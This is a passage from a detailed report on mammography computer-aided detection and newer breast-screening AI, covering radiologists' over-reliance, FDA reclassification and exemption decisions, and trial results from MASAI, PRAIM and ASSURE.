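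Explicit wrong advice can have an even larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Screening CAD only marked places on the mammogram and gave no rating, so these figures are a poor guide to how large its effect was.

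Looking less at unmarked areas can be worthwhile if the software is accurate enough. Jessie Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists were better at telling the two groups apart with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that they spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

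### Reading in the wrong order

The FDA's instructions should have limited over-reliance on CAD. If radiologists had always finished their ordinary reading before looking at the marks, and had read as carefully as before, CAD could not have reduced recalls or sensitivity. Both were slightly lower with CAD in the 2015 study. The differences could be due to chance, but if either was real, some radiologists were not using CAD as intended.

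Nobody knows how often radiologists looked at the CAD marks first, because the large community studies recorded whether a clinic used CAD but not when the radiologist looked at the marks.

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether readers do better when they examine an image before seeing the computer's marks. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched the image first missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which the order hardly mattered. Radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they saw it after making their own reading.

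Warnings don't reliably stop people from relying too much on computer-aided detection (CAD). In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference in one experiment, while a stronger warning with more instructions reduced over-reliance in another. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, telling people how accurate the software is can make them rely on it more.

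### Experiments and ordinary work

Radiologists may also read differently when they know they are in a study. Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which radiologists' accuracy on a test set was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. One reason is that test sets contain far more cancer. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rarer, and that only about 0.4% of women in North American screening have cancer.

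If radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, there are more missed cancers for CAD to catch, so it is not obvious that CAD would be less useful in clinics. The effect would reduce CAD's benefit only if rarity also made radiologists more likely to dismiss correct marks or to take the absence of a mark as reassurance.

Artificial test sets cannot fully explain why the gains did not appear in practice. Freer and Ulissey, and the researchers who repeated their design, worked in real clinics with ordinary numbers of cancers. The seven large sequential studies that Nishikawa pooled showed a 9.3% gain in sensitivity, close to the 9.9% in his laboratory test. In these studies, unlike in ordinary practice, radiologists had to record a decision before they saw the software's marks.

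The gain from computer-aided detection (CAD) in sequential studies may have been partly an artefact of reading each mammogram twice. Or it may have been real, with the recorded first decision keeping radiologists from leaning on CAD's marks. A trial could test these explanations by randomly assigning mammograms to one reading without CAD, to CAD after a recorded first reading, or to CAD used as the radiologist chose. If the recorded first reading led to the best final results, clinics could require it. If it did no better than reading without CAD, the sequential studies overstated the benefit. Such a trial would need hundreds of thousands of women in each group, which may be why the question is still open.

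### The switch from film to digital

Another suggestion is that digital images made radiologists better at reading without help, leaving less for CAD to add. The figures give this some support. In the 2007 study, the seven facilities missed about 20 of every 100 cancers on film before they installed CAD. In the 2015 study, radiologists using digital images without CAD missed about 13. If CAD caught the same share of missed cancers in both cases, its benefit would be about a third smaller with digital images.

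But it wouldn't disappear, and the women and clinics in the two studies also differed. More importantly, the 2011 study that NEJM Clinician summarised found that CAD did not improve sensitivity even on film. The switch to digital imaging may have reduced a small benefit further, but it cannot explain that earlier result.

### Which explanations fit the results

Dismissal and over-reliance together explain fairly well why DCIS increased but invasive cancers did not. In a study that Muralidhar and colleagues describe, the software marked 86% of missed calcifications, a common sign of DCIS, but only 73% of missed masses. Radiologists therefore had more reason to trust its marks on calcifications, while masses were more likely to go unmarked and be missed as a result. Radiologists learning to dismiss false marks would also explain why the extra recalls faded in later studies. Nobody has tested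 this explanation directly in clinics.

| Explanation | Fit with the clinic results | Main gap in the evidence | Would a better algorithm help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful marks are rare | Explains little without a change in behaviour | Effect of rarity on responses to marks in clinics | Yes, if it made far fewer false marks |
| Radiologists dismiss correct marks | Good | How often this happened in clinics | Partly, since distrust can persist |
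| Radiologists rely on the absence of marks | Good, especially for masses | How often this happened in clinics | Partly, but greater trust could make the remaining errors more harmful |
| Radiologists look at marks too early | Plausible | How many did so | No, unless the software enforced the order |
| Experiments change behaviour | Plausible | Whether the gains in sequential studies were real | No |
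| Digital images left less to gain | Poor, because film studies found no benefit | Size of the effect | No |

Radiology Today described it as open to debate whether CAD's shortcomings lay in the technology or in the people using it. The two are hard to separate. Alberdi and colleagues, borrowing from reliability engineering, treated the radiologist and the software as parts of one system. Its sensitivity can be written as:

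*sensitivity = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

Here *p* is the share of cancers that the CAD software marks, *a* is the chance that a radiologist using the software recalls a woman whose cancer it marked, and *b* is the chance of recall if it did not mark her cancer.

The companies had measured only one of these three, *p*, and only for missed cancers. Later experiments measured *a* and *b*, but in staged readings with unusual numbers of cancers. In a clinic, *a* and *b* can change with the number of false marks, how rare cancer is, the time available, the reading order and the radiologist's skill. They may also change when a new version of the software gives radiologists reason to trust it more or less. A higher *p* therefore does not guarantee that radiologists will find more cancers. In an editorial published with the 2026 eye-tracking study, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess argued for testing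 complete diagnostic systems instead of algorithms alone.

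## Long use as evidence: lighter review and a refused exemption, 2018–2026

In June 2018, almost three years after Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD on digital mammograms, the FDA proposed to make such software easier to bring to market. New mammography CAD products would need 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. The FDA finalized the change in January 2020, partly because the older products had been on sale for about 20 years with almost no reports of harm.

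### The case for lighter review

The FDA's proposal, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), covered software that marks possible disease on mammograms, breast ultrasound images, and chest and dental X-rays. The FDA had approved 11 such products since 1998. Similar software for lung and colon CT scans already went through the 510(k) route as Class II, or moderate-risk, devices.

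Before the change, the FDA's advisers discussed CAD in 2008 and 2009, and the agency published guidance on testing it in 2012. In April 2015 the agency announced that it was considering moving these products to Class II, and nobody objected. Lehman and colleagues published their study five months later.

The FDA compared the safety of the two groups by counting adverse-event reports and recalls. It had received one adverse-event report about the approved products in their whole history, and none in the previous ten years. There had been three recalls of these products. The only one in those ten years happened because a company had distributed software without approval. The CT software had no recalls or adverse-event reports in the same ten years. The FDA inferred that the two groups had similar safety profiles and should face similar controls. But the counts would also look similar if people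 rarely report the harms of either kind of software.

The FDA gave the community studies little attention. It cited four publications, all in its discussion of risks, including Gur's 2004 study and Fenton's 2013 study of Medicare records. It did not cite Fenton's 2007 and 2011 studies or Lehman's 2015 study, the three that measured both sensitivity and specificity in ordinary clinics. The FDA listed unnecessary imaging and biopsies as a risk and warned that radiologists who ignored the reading instructions might have lower sensitivity. It did not discuss whether radiologists found more cancers with the approved products than without them.

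In the FDA's defence, the law did not require it to find that the earlier products had helped anyone. To move a device to Class II, the agency must conclude that "special controls" (requirements written for that type of device) can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The law did limit the agency to publicly available evidence, but the community studies were public, and they were relevant to whether the planned tests could predict effectiveness in clinics.

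One of the two commenters on the proposal asked the FDA to require data from clinical use where necessary, so that it could compare a product's performance in practice with its test results. The FDA refused in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), citing "nearly 20 years of experience" in which it had not required postmarket studies and had seen no signals that they were necessary. It added that it could still order surveillance of a particular device under other powers.

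The statement about postmarket studies appears to conflict with the agency's own device records, which show that it approved a protocol for a post-approval study of the ImageChecker in February 1999. The reasoning is also circular, because the FDA treated the lack of incident reports as a reason not to require comparative studies, which can reveal small losses of accuracy that incident reports cannot. Outside researchers had already published findings that the agency might have called signals, including the extra recalls and biopsies in Fenton's 2007 study.

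### What a maker now has to show

The special controls took effect on 21 February 2020. A maker must supply test results showing that the software "improves reader performance in the intended use population" when people follow the instructions. The tests must use suitable measures, such as sensitivity, specificity or an ROC curve, and include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the intended patients, the reading order, the training users need and the situations where the software is likely to fail.

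This is stricter in one respect than the approvals of 1998 to 2002, because makers must now address what radiologists do with the marks.

However, the improvement only has to appear in a test. Screening CAD raised radiologists' sensitivity in Nishikawa's laboratory test, so an older-generation product might have passed a reader study without adding any benefit in clinics.

Some makers can also avoid a reader study. The regulation accepts standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable". In its 2018 proposal, the FDA explained that if a new product has the same intended use as its predicate but different technology, running both on the same representative set of images may be enough. Under its guidance, the FDA may recommend a clinical performance study for a CAD clearance, depending on the product.

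### How equivalence carries old evidence forward

A device can serve as a predicate for 510(k) clearance only if it does not need premarket approval. No mammography CAD product in the approved group could therefore be a predicate until the 2020 reclassification, which made all of them eligible. A company could then compare its software with one of these products and rely on whatever evidence supported that product.

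The benefit of a new product can be split into two parts:

*benefit of the new product = benefit of the predicate + difference between the two*

Here "benefit" means the improvement over reading without software. A side-by-side comparison measures only the difference between the new product and its predicate, so evidence of the predicate's benefit has to come from its own history. But a product qualifies as a predicate because it is lawfully on the market, whether or not anyone has measured its benefit in use. Past marketing thus becomes evidence for new products. For screening CAD, the 2015 study suggested a gain in sensitivity of at most about one percentage point, so a new product that only matched such a predicate could be expected to add no more than that.

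Small losses can also build up. If each new product is half a percentage point less sensitive than the one before, the loss after four generations is two points. A test with a few hundred cancers would almost certainly miss each half-point drop, so every company could honestly report that its product matched its predicate. A reader study that compares reading with and without the new software protects against this because it measures the whole benefit again.

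Newer AI often rates how suspicious a finding is as well as marking it, and the FDA puts such products in a separate category, detection-and-diagnosis software. It created the category in May 2018 for OsteoDetect, which looks for wrist fractures (Hyman, *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software*, 2018). OsteoDetect came through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. The FDA did not publish the formal order, *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025), until June 2025, when the classification had already applied for seven years.

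Carey, in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, quotes the agency's explanation that a De Novo device "can serve as a predicate for future devices of that type". Later companies can then use the "less burdensome 510(k) process". In November 2021, the FDA cleared MammoScreen 2.0, an AI tool for mammograms, under the regulation first created for OsteoDetect, which detects wrist fractures (FDA, 2021). This shows how much one category can cover, but not that MammoScreen's maker compared it with OsteoDetect, since a predicate must have the same intended use.

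### What an absence of reports can show

On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), took the argument from missing reports much further. It proposed to exempt 83 types of Class II device and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. The list included CAD for chest X-rays, according to the American College of Radiology's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions* (2021). HHS had counted reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events. AuntMinnie's *FDA proposal to relax 510(k) rules on AI raises eyebrows* reported that 35 of the 184 device classes under review had no reports from 2010 to 2020.

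The new administration withdrew the plan three months later. HHS and FDA objected in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) that the plan rested "solely on a tally of adverse events" and covered even some home ventilators. According to JD Supra, the agencies faulted the data because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody verifies that the device caused the event, and the database does not show how often people use a device. They added that such data "may provide little or no information about effectiveness" (quoted in Mintz's *FDA Reverses 11th Hour HHS Action*, 2021).

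Only 15 months earlier, the FDA had cited the lack of reports about CAD when it declined to require data from clinics. The two decisions don't completely contradict each other, because in 2020 the agency kept premarket review and also relied on its experience with earlier applications. But the faults it identified in 2021 applied equally to the CAD reports.

If nobody has seen a harmful event in *n* uses of a device, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. This assumes that the event happens with the same probability *p* in each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no events in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

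American radiologists used CAD on perhaps 20 million screening mammograms a year in the decade before the 2018 proposal, or 200 million in all. If people had recognised and reported every harmful event, ten years without a report would mean that such events happened in fewer than one examination in 67 million. If they report only a share *r* of events, the bound becomes 3/(*nr*):

| Share of harmful events that people report | Upper bound on the rate after 200 million uses without a report |
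|---|---|
| All | 1 in 67 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| None | No bound |

The value of the record therefore depends on *r*, which differs greatly between kinds of event. If the software crashes, puts one woman's marks on another's images or suddenly stops marking anything, staff will probably notice and can trace the fault to the software. Even if they report only one such failure in 100, a decade without reports is good evidence that these failures are rare. A very large fall in cancer detection would also be hard to overlook, though a clinic would more likely find it in its own figures than in an incident report.

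A small loss of sensitivity, by contrast, would give doctors no reason to report a faulty device, because the software would have worked as designed. Suppose the difference in the 2015 study, 87.3% sensitivity without CAD and 85.3% with it, was not due to chance. Among 500 women with cancer, radiologists would miss about 64 cancers without CAD and 74 with it. Nobody could identify the ten extra women, because overlooking a cancer is the same kind of mistake with or without CAD.

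A clinic could not detect the loss by counting missed cancers, either. It would have to screen about 100,000 women to reach 500 cancers, and two groups of that size would often differ by ten misses through chance alone. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 4,600 cancers in each group, which means screening more than 900,000 women per group, to have a good chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points.

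A loss of this size would mean about 20,000 additional missed cancers across 200 million examinations. Ten years without a report would be unsurprising if people reported fewer than about one in 6,700 of these misses. A reporting rate that low is easy to believe when nobody can trace the misses to the software.

CAD's history is a rough check on how well adverse-event reporting worked. If Fenton and colleagues were right in 2007, CAD led radiologists at the seven facilities that used it to recall about 900 more healthy women and send about 90 more women for biopsies. Yet by 2018 the FDA had received only one adverse-event report in total for the 11 approved products.

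An absence of reports is even weaker evidence of benefit, because software that never helped anyone find a cancer would create no incident to report. The FDA would have received as many reports about a useless product as about one that saved thousands of lives, if neither caused visible accidents.

### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, a company that sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries, petitioned the FDA on 22 October 2025 for a partial exemption from 510(k) review. The petition covered software for detection, diagnosis, or both, and software for triage, which puts urgent scans at the top of a radiologist's list. Under the proposal, a maker with one earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software could launch other products of those types without a new filing. To do the same with triage software, it would need an earlier clearance for triage software.

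In return, makers would have to monitor their products after release and sell only to sites that trained their users, as ACR (2026) explained in its comments. The existing special controls would still apply. Under the U.S. Code, such a petition counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days.

Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* argues for the exemption. The company's nine American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans, while comprehensive systems elsewhere check an image for more than 100. The company estimates that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The country could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and in rural areas, a chest X-ray taken at night may wait a long time for a radiologist. If AI would catch a dangerous finding sooner, keeping it out of use also harms patients, and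 that harm doesn't appear in adverse-event reports either.

The record of screening CAD arguably supports the petition better than the shortage of radiologists does. Tests before approval had predicted gains that researchers could not find in clinics, which is a good reason to move effort from premarket tests to measurement in use. But this works only if someone compares what happens to patients with and without the software. A maker could monitor whether its software still runs as expected, or how often radiologists agree with it, and learn almost nothing about whether patients benefit.

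The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It warned that failures in radiology AI "may be silent", appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses rather than malfunctions. A company that does well with mammograms may do badly with lung nodules, because the patients, images and sources of error differ. RSNA also considered monitoring after release too underdeveloped to replace premarket review.

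The ACR neither supported nor opposed the exemption outright, but it passed on its members' doubts. Large hospitals might be able to check a new product themselves, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer, and insurers don't pay for this checking. The public would also lose the summaries that the FDA publishes with each clearance, which are the main public source of information on how these products perform. If the FDA granted the petition, the ACR wanted it to require public summaries and participation in an independent national registry. The ACR had an interest in the registry condition because it runs one and suggested it as an example, but an outside comparison across clinics would correct a weakness in the petition.

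The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the petition had drawn more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. The agency objected that manufacturers would judge the risks of their own products and choose monitoring plans to match, and that it would have no way to evaluate those plans. It also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

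One factor the FDA considers for an exemption is whether users would readily detect changes that make a device less safe or effective before they cause harm. The petition argued that radiologists would, because they look at the same images as the software. The FDA disagreed, saying that an individual patient's true diagnosis may not be known until after a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot be sure whether a suspicious finding is cancer without a biopsy.

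The FDA was right about this, but its answer also weakens the argument it made in 2020. If radiologists cannot easily recognise the software's errors, they cannot report them, so two decades with hardly any reports are weak evidence of how often the errors happen.

The other main dispute was over a company's track record. The FDA disclosed that over several years it had put every application under one CAD product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a CAD product on the market. The FDA took this as evidence that experience with one product does not ensure sound testing of the next. Harrison.ai replied that if every application is put on hold, the evidence requirements deserve a closer look.

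The figure fits both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what happened after the holds. If companies had to withdraw or improve their products, the reviews were catching real problems. If the FDA cleared the same software after more paperwork, the company has a point. In either case, one clearance was a poor guide to whether the next application would satisfy the FDA, and the petition depended on its being a good one.

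As an alternative, the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans, which let a maker describe updates in advance and then release them without a new application each time. Harrison.ai thought these useful but insufficient. It wants the FDA to accept standalone studies, which test the software without a radiologist, as the main evidence in place of reader studies. It argues that clinicians routinely check AI output. The ACR similarly suggested that reader studies may become less relevant if only people qualified to interpret the images can use a product.

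Screening CAD is a counterexample, because its users were qualified radiologists, yet those in Nishikawa's experiment dismissed most of its correct marks. A reader study can overestimate the benefit in clinics, but without one, a company can sell its software before anyone has tested what doctors do with the output.

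## Trials of newer mammography AI, 2021–2026

In February 2022 two American specialists in breast screening warned that radiology was about to repeat its experience with CAD. Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had co-written Fenton's 2007 study, and Christoph Lee worked at the University of Washington. Elmore and Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, drew four lessons from that history, which AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* summarised:

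- Nobody knows how far AI output sways radiologists, who probably defer to it too much if they see it before forming their own opinion.
- Insurers should pay for AI because it improves patients' outcomes, not because it does well in artificial tests. Since outcome evidence takes years, they could start paying earlier on condition that someone collects it.
- The FDA should keep evaluating products after release, for example on new sets of images that keep up with changes in equipment and patients.
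- Lawmakers should settle who is liable when a radiologist using AI misses a cancer.

They also wanted evidence that, in large, ordinary screening populations, AI helps radiologists find more invasive cancers with a poor outlook and reduces interval cancers. Three large studies since then cover more than 1.1 million screenings, but researchers have reported interval cancer results for only one.

### From marks to scores

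The ImageChecker's designers decided in advance what the software should look for. With deep learning, developers instead give a large neural network many images with the correct answers, and training adjusts the network until it detects useful patterns, including some that nobody specified.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe Vara MG, a German product, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Its developers built it using more than two million images, labelled as normal, benign or malignant from radiologists' reports and biopsies. They checked the "normal" labels against the women's next screening, and radiologists outlined areas on more than 200,000 of the images. The software scores each image, then combines these scores with those from any earlier mammograms into one score for the whole examination.

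Screening CAD marked suspicious spots but did not sort examinations. A clinic can use a score for the whole examination to decide how many radiologists, if any, should read it. It might send high-scoring mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, or leave the lowest-scoring ones unread. Transpara, a Dutch product, scores examinations from 1 to 10 and also marks suspicious areas.

An updated algorithm can get better at detecting cancers that radiologists already find without getting better at detecting those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%,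 compared with 45.0% with the older version.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for modern mammography AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of the older of those two versions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's marks.

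The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that means 90 single readings and two readings for each of the other ten, or 110 instead of 200. The expected reduction is therefore 45%, and the interim analysis reported 44.3%. This reduction follows almost directly from the sorting rule, so the trial had to establish whether the rule left women worse off.

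The interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase.

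Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
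| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of interval cancers is a stronger test than the number of cancers detected. Radiologists can raise detection by recalling more women or by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. Neither would, on its own, reduce the number of women who develop a cancer that screening has just missed. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. They are still a surrogate outcome, and they are rare. In MASAI there were about 82 with AI and 93 without.

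With numbers that small, the researchers could not expect to prove a modest improvement. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a 12% fall in interval cancers. MASAI instead used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a method that saves a lot of work, since a programme might adopt it even if it only matched double reading.

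The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin. The result is compatible with anything from six fewer to three more interval cancers per 10,000 women screened. The differences in tumour size and type all favoured AI, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

The value of a non-inferiority result, like that of equivalence to a predicate, depends on how good the comparison method is. Elmore and Lee had complained that companies could win FDA clearance just by matching CAD in a small reader study. MASAI compared AI with double reading, a more demanding standard.

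### Where the gain in sensitivity comes from

The increase in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, and supporters quote it more than any other figure. Much of the increase would have appeared even if AI had prevented no missed cancers, so it is not direct evidence that AI prevented them.

The researchers could count only cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which came to light in the next two years. With AI, the rates were 6.4 and 1.55 per 1,000 women, so sensitivity was 80.5% (6.4 out of 7.95). If AI had left the interval cancer rate at 1.76, sensitivity would have been 78.4% (6.4 out of 8.16). About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would ever have harmed the women.

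Radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group of about 53,000 women than in the other group, and the AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups began with the same number of cancers, about 64 of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screen or not at all. Finding a cancer one screen earlier can benefit a woman, but finding one that would never have been detected otherwise is overdiagnosis, which exposes her to treatment she did not need.

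The European position paper takes the optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Dangerous cancers look like this when radiologists catch them early, but so do many slow-growing ones. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer and not for cancer in situ. This doesn't rule out a surge in DCIS, because DCIS rarely causes symptoms between screens and so seldom counts as missed. Topol's *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* reports a 24% increase in invasive cancers. Since the overall increase was 29%, detection of non-invasive cancers must have risen by more than 29%.

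### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI and closer to ordinary practice. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study included 119 radiologists, and the sites used mammography machines from five makers. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's AI software. Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

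The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The software thus enforced an order that the FDA could only ask for with the ImageChecker, in which the radiologist judges the images before seeing the software's marks.

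In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. They recalled 541 women as a result and diagnosed 204 cancers, 142 of them invasive. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas the estimate for MammoReader was thousands of false marks for every mark that could change the outcome. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably true of most of them, although the second reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of those women had cancer until they have been followed for two to three years.

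After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without.

The reliability of these figures depends on the adjustment for differences between the two groups. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose their software. Some read all the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together and doubtful cases were easier to discuss when everyone had made notes in the same program. As a result, the mammograms read without AI included more of the suspicious ones. The researchers called this "severe selection bias" and replaced their original plan of analysis.

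| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The new method estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, based on who the readers were and whether the software had tagged it as normal. It then gave the most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. With this method, the estimated gain in detection more than doubled, and the estimated effect on recalls changed from a clear increase to a slight decrease.

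The adjustment is reasonable, and the researchers tested it in several ways. In one test, they replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and the method found a difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could not exclude a remaining bias of several percentage points. The adjustment also could not correct for other influences on a radiologist's choice, such as how difficult a mammogram looked. Sending suspicious mammograms to the comparison group would have made AI look worse at finding cancer, so the gain in detection is probably real. The size of that gain and the finding that recalls did not rise are less certain.

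PRAIM does poorly on Elmore and Lee's test. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, radiologists found 30% more of the slowest-growing grade and 29% fewer of the fastest-growing. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, but they are in the wrong direction for a tool meant to catch dangerous cancers. Community studies of CAD had also found more DCIS without a clear gain in invasive cancer.

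The "normal" tags may also have made some radiologists less careful. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among about 155,000 tagged mammograms (1.3 per 10,000). In the comparison group, they found 25 among about 107,000 (2.3 per 10,000). The software had assigned the same tag to those mammograms, but the radiologists had not opened the AI viewer. Both counts are very small, the difference is close to what chance could produce, and the groups differed in other ways. Still, the result fits laboratory evidence that readers miss more cancers when software flags nothing.

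### Results from American clinics

ASSURE, one of the largest American studies of modern mammography AI, covered 109 clinics in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared 370,692 examinations from before the clinics adopted AI with 208,891 from afterwards. The same 96 radiologists read both sets. Most of the authors worked for DeepHealth, which makes the software, though Lee, Elmore's co-author from 2022, did not.

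DeepHealth's software rated each examination on a four-level scale and drew boxes around suspicious areas. If a mammogram scored high enough but the first radiologist had not recalled it, a breast specialist also reviewed it. If the specialist also found the mammogram suspicious, the two radiologists discussed the case, and the first made the final decision. About 8% of examinations had this extra review.

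| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 4.4% | 5.0% |

For every 10,000 women screened, the clinics found about ten more cancers and recalled about 60 more women, or six additional recalls for each additional cancer. Fenton and colleagues had estimated 157 recalls per additional cancer for CAD in 2007, and even Freer and Ulissey's favourable study implied 19. The gain was similar for Black, Hispanic and white women, and for women with and without dense breasts, which make cancers harder to see. If these results hold up, the tool is far better than CAD was.

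However, the study cannot separate the software's effect from that of a second human reader, who was chosen for experience and good results. It also compared periods before and after adoption, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the 22% increase. The period with AI ran from August to December 2022 and began about two months after the clinics adopted the system. If Nishikawa's model of CAD applies here, some of the increase is a first-year effect that would fade even if the software kept working equally well.

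Louis and colleagues did not have enough follow-up to report sensitivity, interval cancers or tumour stage. They cited instead an earlier reader study, in which the same software raised radiologists' sensitivity from 80.8% to 89.6%. Constance Lehman, who led the 2015 study of CAD, had cautioned in RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening* that such results were unlikely to translate directly into community practice. The company recorded no adverse events, but this is weak evidence about missed cancers.

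In both periods, the radiologists could still see marks from the ImageChecker. Nearly 25 years after its approval, and years after the extra payment had ended, it was part of the standard care that DeepHealth tested its product against.

### Other ways of using the score

Results vary much more for recalls than for detection. In another before-and-after comparison, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls fell by about a fifth when Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In a prospective study published in March 2026, radiologists did not read the mammograms that AI rated as low risk, about two-thirds of the total. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that detection and recalls both rose by about 15%. The additional recalls were therefore about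 as likely to find cancer as the usual ones, which is a good result because extra recalls normally find much less. But any cancers among the unread mammograms would become apparent only later.

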